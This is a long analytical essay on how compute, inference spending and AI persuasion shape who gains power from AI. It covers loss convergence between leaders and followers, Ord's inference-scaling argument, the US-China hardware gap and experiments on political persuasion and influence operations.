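C is effective computation, meaning the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of computation can lower. The "meek" follower's budget stays at $1,000 per training run. Gundlach and colleagues assume that chips improve by a factor of 1.4 and algorithms by a factor of 2.8 each year, so the follower's effective computation still grows about 3.9-fold a year. The leader starts with the same budget but multiplies it by about 3.6 every year, so its effective computation grows 14-fold a year.

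With these numbers, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years, the leader uses more than 300,000 times as much computation as the follower, but the gap has fallen to 0.09. After 20 years it is 0.01. The gap shrinks because both are approaching the same minimum loss, and the leader has less room left to improve.

The result assumes that the follower gets the same improvements in chips and algorithms as the leader, and that both learn from the same kind of text. Under an older estimate of how loss falls with computation, the gap takes about ten years to peak. The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models in a fixed price range were converging with the best ones, but the gap for models of a fixed size seemed to be constant or growing.

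Models with similar loss can also differ greatly in usable ability. Gundlach and colleagues concede that a model must learn the rules of arithmetic to predict the few tokens that depend on them, although those tokens barely affect its average loss. Loss also does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as coding and get feedback on the results. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. These scores are a strong reason to doubt that equal loss means equal ability, though followers can use reinforcement learning too, as DeepSeek did.

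*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, argues that the prediction depends on which measure of performance people value. The team proves that the gap always shrinks to zero on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a limit, the gap usually persists unless performance grows extremely slowly with computation. Two models can therefore converge in how often they get a single step right while diverging in the length of the tasks they can complete.

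Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough. The other wants to hand over longer and longer projects and will keep benefiting from a better model. Even on measures with an upper limit, the gap between cheap and better models may grow for years before it closes.

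## Buying more capability from the same model

Two customers of the same AI company can get very different results from the same model if one takes its first answer and the other pays for it to reason for hours, try many approaches or work as a team of copies. The extra money pays for inference compute. If that extra compute makes the results much better, rich actors can pull ahead even when everyone has access to the same models.

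### Four ways to spend more on one problem

The simplest way to get more capability from the same model is to let it reason longer, so it can build on earlier steps and correct mistakes before it answers. Some models adjust the amount of reasoning to the difficulty of the task, which *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls internal scaling.

Another way is to make many attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 100 give a 99% chance. But someone has to find the successful attempt. For a computer program, that may only require running tests. Where no test exists, users can take the most common answer or ask another model to choose, though both methods are less reliable than testing.

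Search explores partial solutions instead of complete ones. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero ran its neural network thousands of times to look ahead through possible moves and replies. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) gives the program's rating as 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The world's best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. The same network could therefore play like a professional or far better than any human, depending on how much compute it used.

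In a team, several copies of a model work on one problem and share what they find. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, using Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, on 12 tasks. Each copy worked for 12 hours as an agent, which means it could use tools and act over many steps. Ten separate teams of ten agents scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 agents working alone. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested both.

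The reason is partly statistical. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore adds less than the one before. Teamwork raises the mean, and running several separate teams instead of a single large one, which produces only one result, keeps much of the benefit of choosing the best of many attempts.

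### Ord's argument about unequal access

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025), Ord argued that people with more money can buy better answers once a model's performance depends on how much compute it uses for each answer, as it does with these methods. Until shortly before the paper appeared, about a dollar a day had bought everyone the same quality of AI. Ord compared this with Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coca-Cola as everyone else, because no amount of money buys a better one.

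OpenAI had already started to sell extra reasoning. Its first $200 monthly plan included a version of o1 that used more compute for reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* (2024). By late September 2026, the company had Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists more usage at each higher price and includes Astra Ultrafast only in the $500 plan.

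Basic access has become more equal. Since August 2026, free users have been able to send ChatGPT unlimited text messages (Bonifacic 2026, *ChatGPT*). In Mexico, free users still face limits on files, images, voice and in-depth research, and paid plans cost from 110 pesos to 1,700 or more a month (Medina 2026, *ChatGPT gratis*).

Even paying customers can't always get as much usage as they want. OpenAI stopped selling new $200 plans on September 10 because of demand for its GPT-6 Astra model. The plan was due to return on September 30 with about half the previous allowance, though OpenAI said cheaper models would help make up for the cut (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*). Existing subscribers were to lose half their usage from October 30 (Constantin, 2026, *'A new renaissance of creativity'*).

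The current Pro plans differ mostly in speed and how much use they allow, not in the quality of a single answer. Subscribers can still use a larger allowance to get better answers by having the model try again.

### The exchange rate between inference and training

Ord proposed a rule of thumb for comparing inference with pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

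An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a rich user who spends 100 times as much on a task as a poorer user with the same model gets two orders of magnitude more inference. That is equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude more pre-training. Since 10^1.4 is about 25, the rich user gets roughly what the poorer one would get from a model trained with 25 times as much compute.

The poorer user can wait for better models. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a 25-fold gain takes about 1.8 years. By then, the poorer user could get the same result on the original budget from a model that cost no more to train.

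This is only an illustration, and the wait depends on the exchange rate between inference and pre-training. In the October 2025 version of the argument, Ord estimates that ten times more inference is worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training, which would make the wait between 1.2 and 2.6 years. The example also depends on developers offering the more efficient models at the old price, and on extra inference continuing to improve results over the whole hundredfold range. The poorer user catches up only with the rich user's old results. If the rich user also gets the new model and still spends 100 times as much, the gap may remain.

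Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the rule against benchmark results. Models trained with ten times less compute needed about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference to make up for it, which is almost exactly Ord's rate. In the post's worked example, a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10^25 reached with 111,300. That is 14 times as many tokens, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude more. Both results are within Ord's range.

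Developers face the same trade-off when they choose the size of a model. For a given amount of training compute, they can make the model smaller, and train it on more text, than would give the best performance. The smaller model takes less compute to run, so users can make more attempts with the same compute. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute.

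### What bigger budgets have bought

Ord expected extra inference to help most where people can check a solution objectively, as in much of mathematics and programming, and where the task would take a person a long time. An agent that writes software can run it, see an error and try again. A long task has more intermediate steps for the agent to plan and correct, while a question that an expert answers by intuition has few.

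Tests from 2026 broadly support this. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with much larger inference budgets than usual. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and a question counted as solved if any submission was correct.

| Test | Increase in tokens per attempt | Average gain in percentage points |
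|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |

The last two tests started with large inference budgets that grew much less, so their small gains don't show that programming benefits little from more inference. The HealthBench result is stronger evidence that extra inference can add little, since using over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The mathematics result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

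On some tests, repeated attempts helped much more when the models learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. On HealthBench, splitting a fixed budget among ten separate attempts raised the share of questions with at least one passing answer from 50% to 78%. But a patient with ten different answers may not know which one would have passed. A small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that a model can often pick a passing answer, at least on some tests.

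The gains are clearer in cybersecurity, where an attack either works or fails. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Each further gain of that size therefore costs twice as much as the last.

AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, measures the same effect by how long the tasks take humans. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a frontier lead and a large budget reinforce each other.

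Part of this spending pays for more work. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. Human labour also costs more for longer jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the extra compute that larger tasks need from inference scaling, in which a larger budget produces a better result on the same task.

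Very long runs also show diminishing returns. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four commercial agent systems up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems. All four kept improving, but eventually they gained less by continuing than they would have by starting again from scratch. On one programming contest problem, agents levelled off within a few days at most, while the top ten human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to people building up knowledge of a problem as they work on it.

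In a direct contest between two rivals using the same model, a bigger budget raises the chance of winning. Suppose one rival makes *a* independent attempts, the other makes *b*, and each submits its best. Every attempt has the same chance of being the best overall, so the first rival wins with probability a / (a + b), which is Tullock's formula with an exponent of 1. A rival with twice the budget wins 67% of the time, and one with ten times the budget wins 91% of the time. This calculation holds only if both rivals can recognise their best attempt. Liu and colleagues prove an equivalent result for ratings.

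### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no real system at risk.

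Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Several agents read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. Spending on inference replaced some scarce expertise, since the person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

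The problem suited this approach well. According to a post on a cryptography blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack extends well-known tools and involves no fundamentally new mathematics. The agents could also run the attack to see whether it worked.

$100,000 is trivial for a government or a large company but a lot of money for an individual, equal to almost 17 years of OpenAI's $500-a-month plan. It is also the price of one success that Anthropic chose to publish, and other searches may cost as much and find nothing. Anthropic did not report what a weaker model would have achieved with the same budget, so the case doesn't show how much of the success was due to the money rather than the model.

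### When wealth becomes power

Ord's argument implies that wealth will increasingly buy better AI. This gives the wealthy more power only if the better results help them prevail over others, and several things limit how much they help.

The gains from extra inference often level off. Ruiloba Portilla found that returns diminished for models from every period studied, and that models trained with more compute scored higher at any inference budget. A rich actor with an old model therefore can't always match frontier models by spending more on inference. But the number of tokens that models can use productively has generally grown, so today's plateaus may not last.

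Prices also fall quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another that December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Ruiloba Portilla puts the median fall at 73-fold a year on a different set of tests, though the estimates vary widely.

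If costs fall at Epoch AI's rates, a result that costs $100,000 today will cost between $1,000 and $4,000 in two years. Falling costs help poorer actors with threshold tasks, such as checking their own software for known kinds of flaws. Some thresholds are already cheap to reach, since AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. Falling costs help much less in a race. If HAWK had been in use, the first group to find its weakness could have exploited it for months or years before others could afford to look. Epoch AI also warns that costs may start to fall more slowly, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle than their test scores suggest.

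A larger budget may help least when nobody can readily tell a good answer from a bad one. Much of the work of gaining and using power has this problem, including judging an opponent's intentions and choosing a political strategy. The HealthBench result is a reason to doubt that a budget a hundred times larger would produce much better advice on such questions, although medical questions are an imperfect stand-in for them.

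Someone may also have to judge the output. Mythos Preview took about a week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, one of the world's most widely used ciphers. The agents couldn't run the full attack because it would take an impractical amount of computation. Two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct, and the company's staff spent several hundred hours checking it and writing it up. This need for expert judgement protects others from rich buyers who lack expertise, but it gives less protection from intelligence agencies and large companies, which can also hire the experts.

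### Whether open weights lose their importance

By Ord's argument, if good performance takes a great deal of inference, freely downloaded weights are worth less because the user still has to pay to run the model. The same applies to weights stolen from a closed model. In February 2025 Ord thought that open-weight models could become much less valuable and less dangerous. In the October version, he says only that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce their benefits and risks.

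Later evidence supports at most the weaker claim. Wang and colleagues compared teams of the open Qwen model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. The Qwen teams beat five GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of the eight tasks with enough data. On one task, which was to put a difficult mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent did better than one Qwen team, but eight Qwen teams scored 52.0 against 47.9 for five GPT-5.6 Sol agents at the same price. Further GPT-5.6 Sol runs added little because their results were so similar.

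The comparison is limited because every task had an automatic scorer and the GPT-5.6 Sol agents worked separately, so a team of them might have done better. Still, inference scaling can make open weights more valuable when the models are cheap, because users can spend the savings on extra attempts. Someone still has to pay for 80 agents, but the user doesn't need a frontier developer's permission to run them.

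Ord also makes an exception for actors who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding the information needed to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. They may be able to spend a great deal on each task, even if they could never afford to run a model for millions of customers. Inference scaling would then make more models good enough for their purpose, including open-weight models whose safeguards they can remove.

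## Compute as the limit on how much AI labour an actor commands

Once a model can do skilled work, anyone who has its weights can run as many copies as their chips can support. Two actors with the same model can therefore command very different amounts of *AI labour*, the work that running copies of AI models do. The difference comes from their *compute stock*, which is all the AI hardware they own or can reliably use.

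RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) applied this reasoning to countries. It predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would keep a more important advantage because it had far more and better chips. In a passage that *Counting AGIs* quotes, Dario Amodei had already predicted that the hardware used to train a model would later run "millions of instances" of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

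### How many copies a stock of chips can run

The number of copies follows from how much computation the chips can do and how much each copy needs:

copies = (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation) / (operations per token × tokens per second per copy)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes utilisation of 5% to 30% for inference. Producing a token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, and in many large models they are a small part of the total.

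Suppose an actor has 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 10% utilisation. That gives 10^19 usable operations per second. A model with 10^11 active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so the chips produce 50 million tokens a second. If each copy of the model generates 50 tokens a second, the actor can run one million copies at once.

If one actor can run one million AI workers, an actor with seven times the hardware and the same model can run seven million. With a model that needs twice as much computation per token, the larger actor could run only 3.5 million and the smaller one 500,000.

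The formula leaves out memory. A chip has to fetch the model's weights as well as do the arithmetic, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that the slower process determines how fast the chip runs the model. When fetching data is slower, faster arithmetic doesn't let the chip run more copies of the model. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Comparing two actors by operations per second can therefore be quite misleading if they use different chips.

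### From copies to workers

A million copies of an AI model could do the work of more or fewer than a million people. Each copy can run all 168 hours of the week, as many hours as 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, but it may get more or less done in an hour than a person would.

Epoch AI compares tokens instead. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The million copies in the example produce 4.3 trillion tokens a day, the same as 18 million people. Epoch AI also compares the tokens needed to complete a task. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a programming task that takes a person an hour, so by this measure the same copies match 540,000 to 5.4 million people.

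In October 2025, Epoch AI combined both methods to estimate OpenAI's potential workforce. It calculated from the company's hardware and ChatGPT's message counts that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, enough for about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks the model could do, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000 workers. Most of the uncertainty is about what to count as a worker, and it largely cancels out when comparing two actors that run the same model.

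AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its hardware to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. The forecast assumes large efficiency gains before then.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use existing models and projected shipments of the high-speed memory that AI chips need to estimate that chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the range at 33 to 171 million agents at a time. They would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with an estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The agent estimates cover the whole world's supply of chips, and they assume that every chip runs agents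 and that companies finish the data centres in time.

### The gap between the United States and China

Chips differ in quality, so researchers usually measure hardware in H100-equivalents instead of just counting chips. They divide a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.

According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the United States has received about 72% of the AI computing power that chipmakers have delivered worldwide since 2022, and China about 10%, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Dan Wang gives the same ratio in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* and thinks the gap is widening. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

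Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate combines Huawei's chip sales with an estimate of how much power the servers could use, based on the cooling units counted in satellite images. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much compute. With the model and utilisation from the earlier example, Horinger could run about 1.6 million copies and Colossus 2 about 22 million.

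Part of the gap comes from the chips themselves. Huawei's Ascend 910C is equivalent to 0.76 H100s, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 are each equivalent to about 2.5. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates its total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

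Single sites are a poor guide to national totals, though. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest data centres, three of them in China, account for only about 27% of the world's AI computing power. Smuggling also makes China's total hard to know. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, almost nine times what Horinger's servers use.

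Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new computing capacity the world adds is doubling every nine months. If China's stock doubled at that pace, it would take about 25 months to grow sevenfold and reach the present US level. Chinese models lag US models by only about seven months on average, so China may be much further behind in the amount of AI labour it can field than in the quality of that labour.

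### Owned and rented hardware

Actors can rent chips instead of owning them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Developers rent much of what they use from cloud companies, and Chinese companies can rent too. In May 2026, US rules didn't cap how much advanced computing power a customer could use remotely, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Cloud providers don't publish how much Chinese customers rent, so the seven-to-one ratio may overstate the difference in what the two countries' developers can use.

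Small actors can rent a large AI workforce for a short time. Epoch AI estimated that, at October 2025 prices, GPT-5 could do an hour-long programming task for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. A firm with $1 million could therefore have bought 50 to 500 years of full-time work, provided GPT-5 could do the tasks involved.

But renters may be unable to get more capacity when they need it most. In Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch, Jaime Sevilla finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. In a shortage, an owner can move chips from customers' work to its own, while a renter has to outbid others or wait. A provider or its government can also cut a renter off. A long lease lies in between, because it gives the renter reliable access and stops the owner from using the chips itself.

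The largest AI developers are securing compute on a scale few others can match. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* warns that AI could compound incumbents' advantages if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents.

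### Better workers or more of them

A large compute stock can improve AI workers as well as multiply them, because its owner can use some of the chips for training. Epoch AI has modelled this with a simple formula for output:

output ∝ I × T^c

I is the compute an actor uses for inference, and T is the compute used to train its model. The exponent c measures how much inference compute a better-trained model saves. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If two actors run the same open-weight model, T is the same for both, and the one with seven times the hardware produces seven times as much. If that actor instead runs its own model, trained with seven times the training compute, it produces 7 × 7, or 49, times as much, assuming c is 1.

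The second result holds only within limits. Epoch AI notes that training can usually replace inference over at most a few orders of magnitude, and that more training eventually stops improving performance on a given task. On a threshold task that the open model already does well, the advantage falls back to sevenfold.

An owner of compute can also trade quality for quantity. Li and Bye estimate that hardware able to run 33 to 171 million top-tier agents could instead run about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model. That is 11 to 58 times as many agents, which is a worthwhile trade for sorting millions of documents but may not be for designing an aircraft.

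More copies can't always make up for a weaker model, and even the best models still fall short as employees. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two with the highest capability scores, met Epoch's standard for an employee. The estimates of millions of digital workers therefore measure capacity only for the tasks AI can do, and an actor still needs people for the rest.

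### Where extra copies stop helping

Adding AI workers to a single project brings diminishing returns, as it does with people. Suppose 90% of a job can be split among any number of workers and the other 10% has to be done in sequence. A hundred copies of an AI finish it 9.2 times as fast as one, and 700 copies finish it 9.9 times as fast, so an actor with seven times the hardware is only about 8% faster. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that even after AI automates research, progress may be limited by how well millions of virtual researchers can divide, coordinate and recombine their work. Returns diminish much less when the jobs are separate. Checking seven million tax returns takes seven times as many copies as checking one million in the same time, and the copies hardly need to coordinate.

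Other inputs can run out before compute does. If a ministry's officials can approve 500 building permits a day, it gains little by having AI draft 7,000 instead of 1,000. This bottleneck mostly constrains actors who insist on human approval, since a government can avoid it by letting AI approve permits without review. Physical bottlenecks are harder to remove, and some favour China. By Wang's figures, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electricity generation since 2020, ten times as much as the United States. Its government has also focused on using AI in manufacturing. An extra million copies of an AI may be more useful to a country that can quickly build what they design.

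There may also be too little useful work for all the copies. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the coming hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenues would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if they kept growing fivefold a year. If demand falls short, chips will be cheap to rent and hardware will no longer limit most actors. Sevilla's finding that demand is outrunning supply suggests this hasn't happened yet.

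Better algorithms can substitute for hardware too. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, partly because chips have become cheaper. At that rate, an actor could run seven times as many copies of equal quality for the same money after about nine months. But the leader's AI workforce would grow just as fast if it used the same methods. Chinese developers can therefore close the gap with algorithms only if theirs are better than the Americans' and stay secret, which is difficult for companies that publish their models.

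### Compute when models are widely available

The dispute between frontier leads and wide availability is mostly about models, but hardware affects an actor's power in either case. Releasing a model's weights reduces inequality in access to models but makes inequality in chips more important, because when everyone has the same model, the actor with the most chips can run the most AI workers. A frontier leader with too few chips may be able to do things that nobody else can, but only on a small scale.

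The best model and the most hardware don't always belong to the same actor. In November 2026, SpaceX had the largest AI data centre, while Anthropic released the model with the highest score on Epoch AI's capability index. The two advantages are harder to separate between countries, since the United States leads China in both. If China caught up in models, the United States could still run about seven times as many copies. The extra copies would help a great deal with work that divides easily and that existing models do well, such as reading intercepted messages or translating documents, but much less with a single hard problem or work that has to wait for a factory.

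## Influence that needs only adequate AI

A model can write a campaign leaflet, run a dating scam or sort a million social media posts by political opinion without being the best in the world. The diffusion argument's claim that adequate AI is enough should therefore be strongest for influence over people and routine office work. The best evidence is on persuasion, which researchers have measured in large experiments.

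### Single political messages

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten US political issues. They tested the messages in an experiment with 25,982 Americans, including a comparison group that read no message. A message from a model of average size moved readers' opinions by 5.8 percentage points.

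Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. On the fitted line, each doubling of a model's parameters adds only about 0.9 points. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, although the researchers assumed that each of the two had at least 300 billion.

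The likely reason is that a model needs only a threshold level of basic competence to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 3 for writing coherently, staying on topic and arguing for the right side. Models that scored 2 or less persuaded nobody, and persuasiveness rose steeply above 2.5. The best models already had perfect scores. After adjusting for these scores, the researchers found no significant effect of model size on persuasiveness. They had not planned this analysis in advance. They also had not trained any model specifically to persuade, and a model trained that way may have a higher ceiling.

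### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot can answer a person's objections, which a leaflet can't. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 issues. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The study, which appeared in the journal Science, compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

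| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their *post-training*, the training that developers give a model after the first stage. That difference had a larger effect than the 3.2-point gain the researchers would expect from 100 times more compute.

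A second model chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive out of at least 12. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that fits on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. Llama was then at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concludes that very small, widely available models can match massive proprietary ones.

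That conclusion needs a qualification. The model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations about politics, so somebody with only a laptop could not have repeated the work from scratch. Companies that invent good post-training methods may also keep them private, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that powerful actors with privileged access to such methods could gain a substantial advantage.

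### Newer models and expert persuaders

Later models still differ in persuasiveness. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. On immigration, the chatbots raised support for a policy by 20 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted at most a minute, so part of the difference may come from the format and the time people spent.

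In a second experiment in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to the other side and Grok 4 moved 11.8%. The instructions mattered more than the choice of model. Telling GPT-5 to rely on information cut its effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, but the same instruction raised Claude's from 17.4 to 20.3. GPT-5 and Claude were about equally persuasive when each had the instruction that worked better for it. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a campaign could gain as much from testing its prompts as from paying for a better model.

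In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several frontier models with people, including 56 elite debaters who could win up to £1,000. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

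Speed helped because it let the AI make more factual claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Older and cheaper models can also write quickly, so they may share much of this advantage, but the study didn't test any small models.

The owner of a persuasive enough model still needs people to talk to it. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. If a campaign's chatbot moves opinion by 14 points among the voters who talk to it, but only 1% of voters do, average opinion moves by 0.14 points. A rival whose chatbot moves opinion by 10 points but reaches 5% of voters shifts the average by 0.5 points, more than three times as much.

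The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up 5 to 10 months later. Changing people's minds also does not always change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions, but the conversations with the most information, which change the most minds, were less effective at getting people to act.

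An opponent can do little to make people harder to persuade. In experiments, labeling a message as AI-generated has not reduced its effect. But platforms can make voters harder to reach by checking who opens an account, and a rival campaign can answer with its own chatbot.

### Influence operations and fraud

Covert propaganda gives a cleaner test of how much reach matters, because the same model sometimes writes for many accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to the Russian propaganda network Rybar who produced seven posts with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each on a different account. One, on an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while another, on an account with 827 followers, had 57.

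Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides similar evidence. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and most of those that Anthropic found attracted little attention. The operations that reached the most people had state media to distribute their work. In the Central African Republic, for example, a Russian operator used Claude to write for an FM radio station. Anthropic stopped several operations early, which partly explains why so many found no audience, and it may have missed the most successful ones.

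This work requires only fluent text in the right language and style. None of the influence operations used Anthropic's most capable models. That may be because Anthropic restricts access to some of those models and guards them more closely, rather than because the operators had no use for them.

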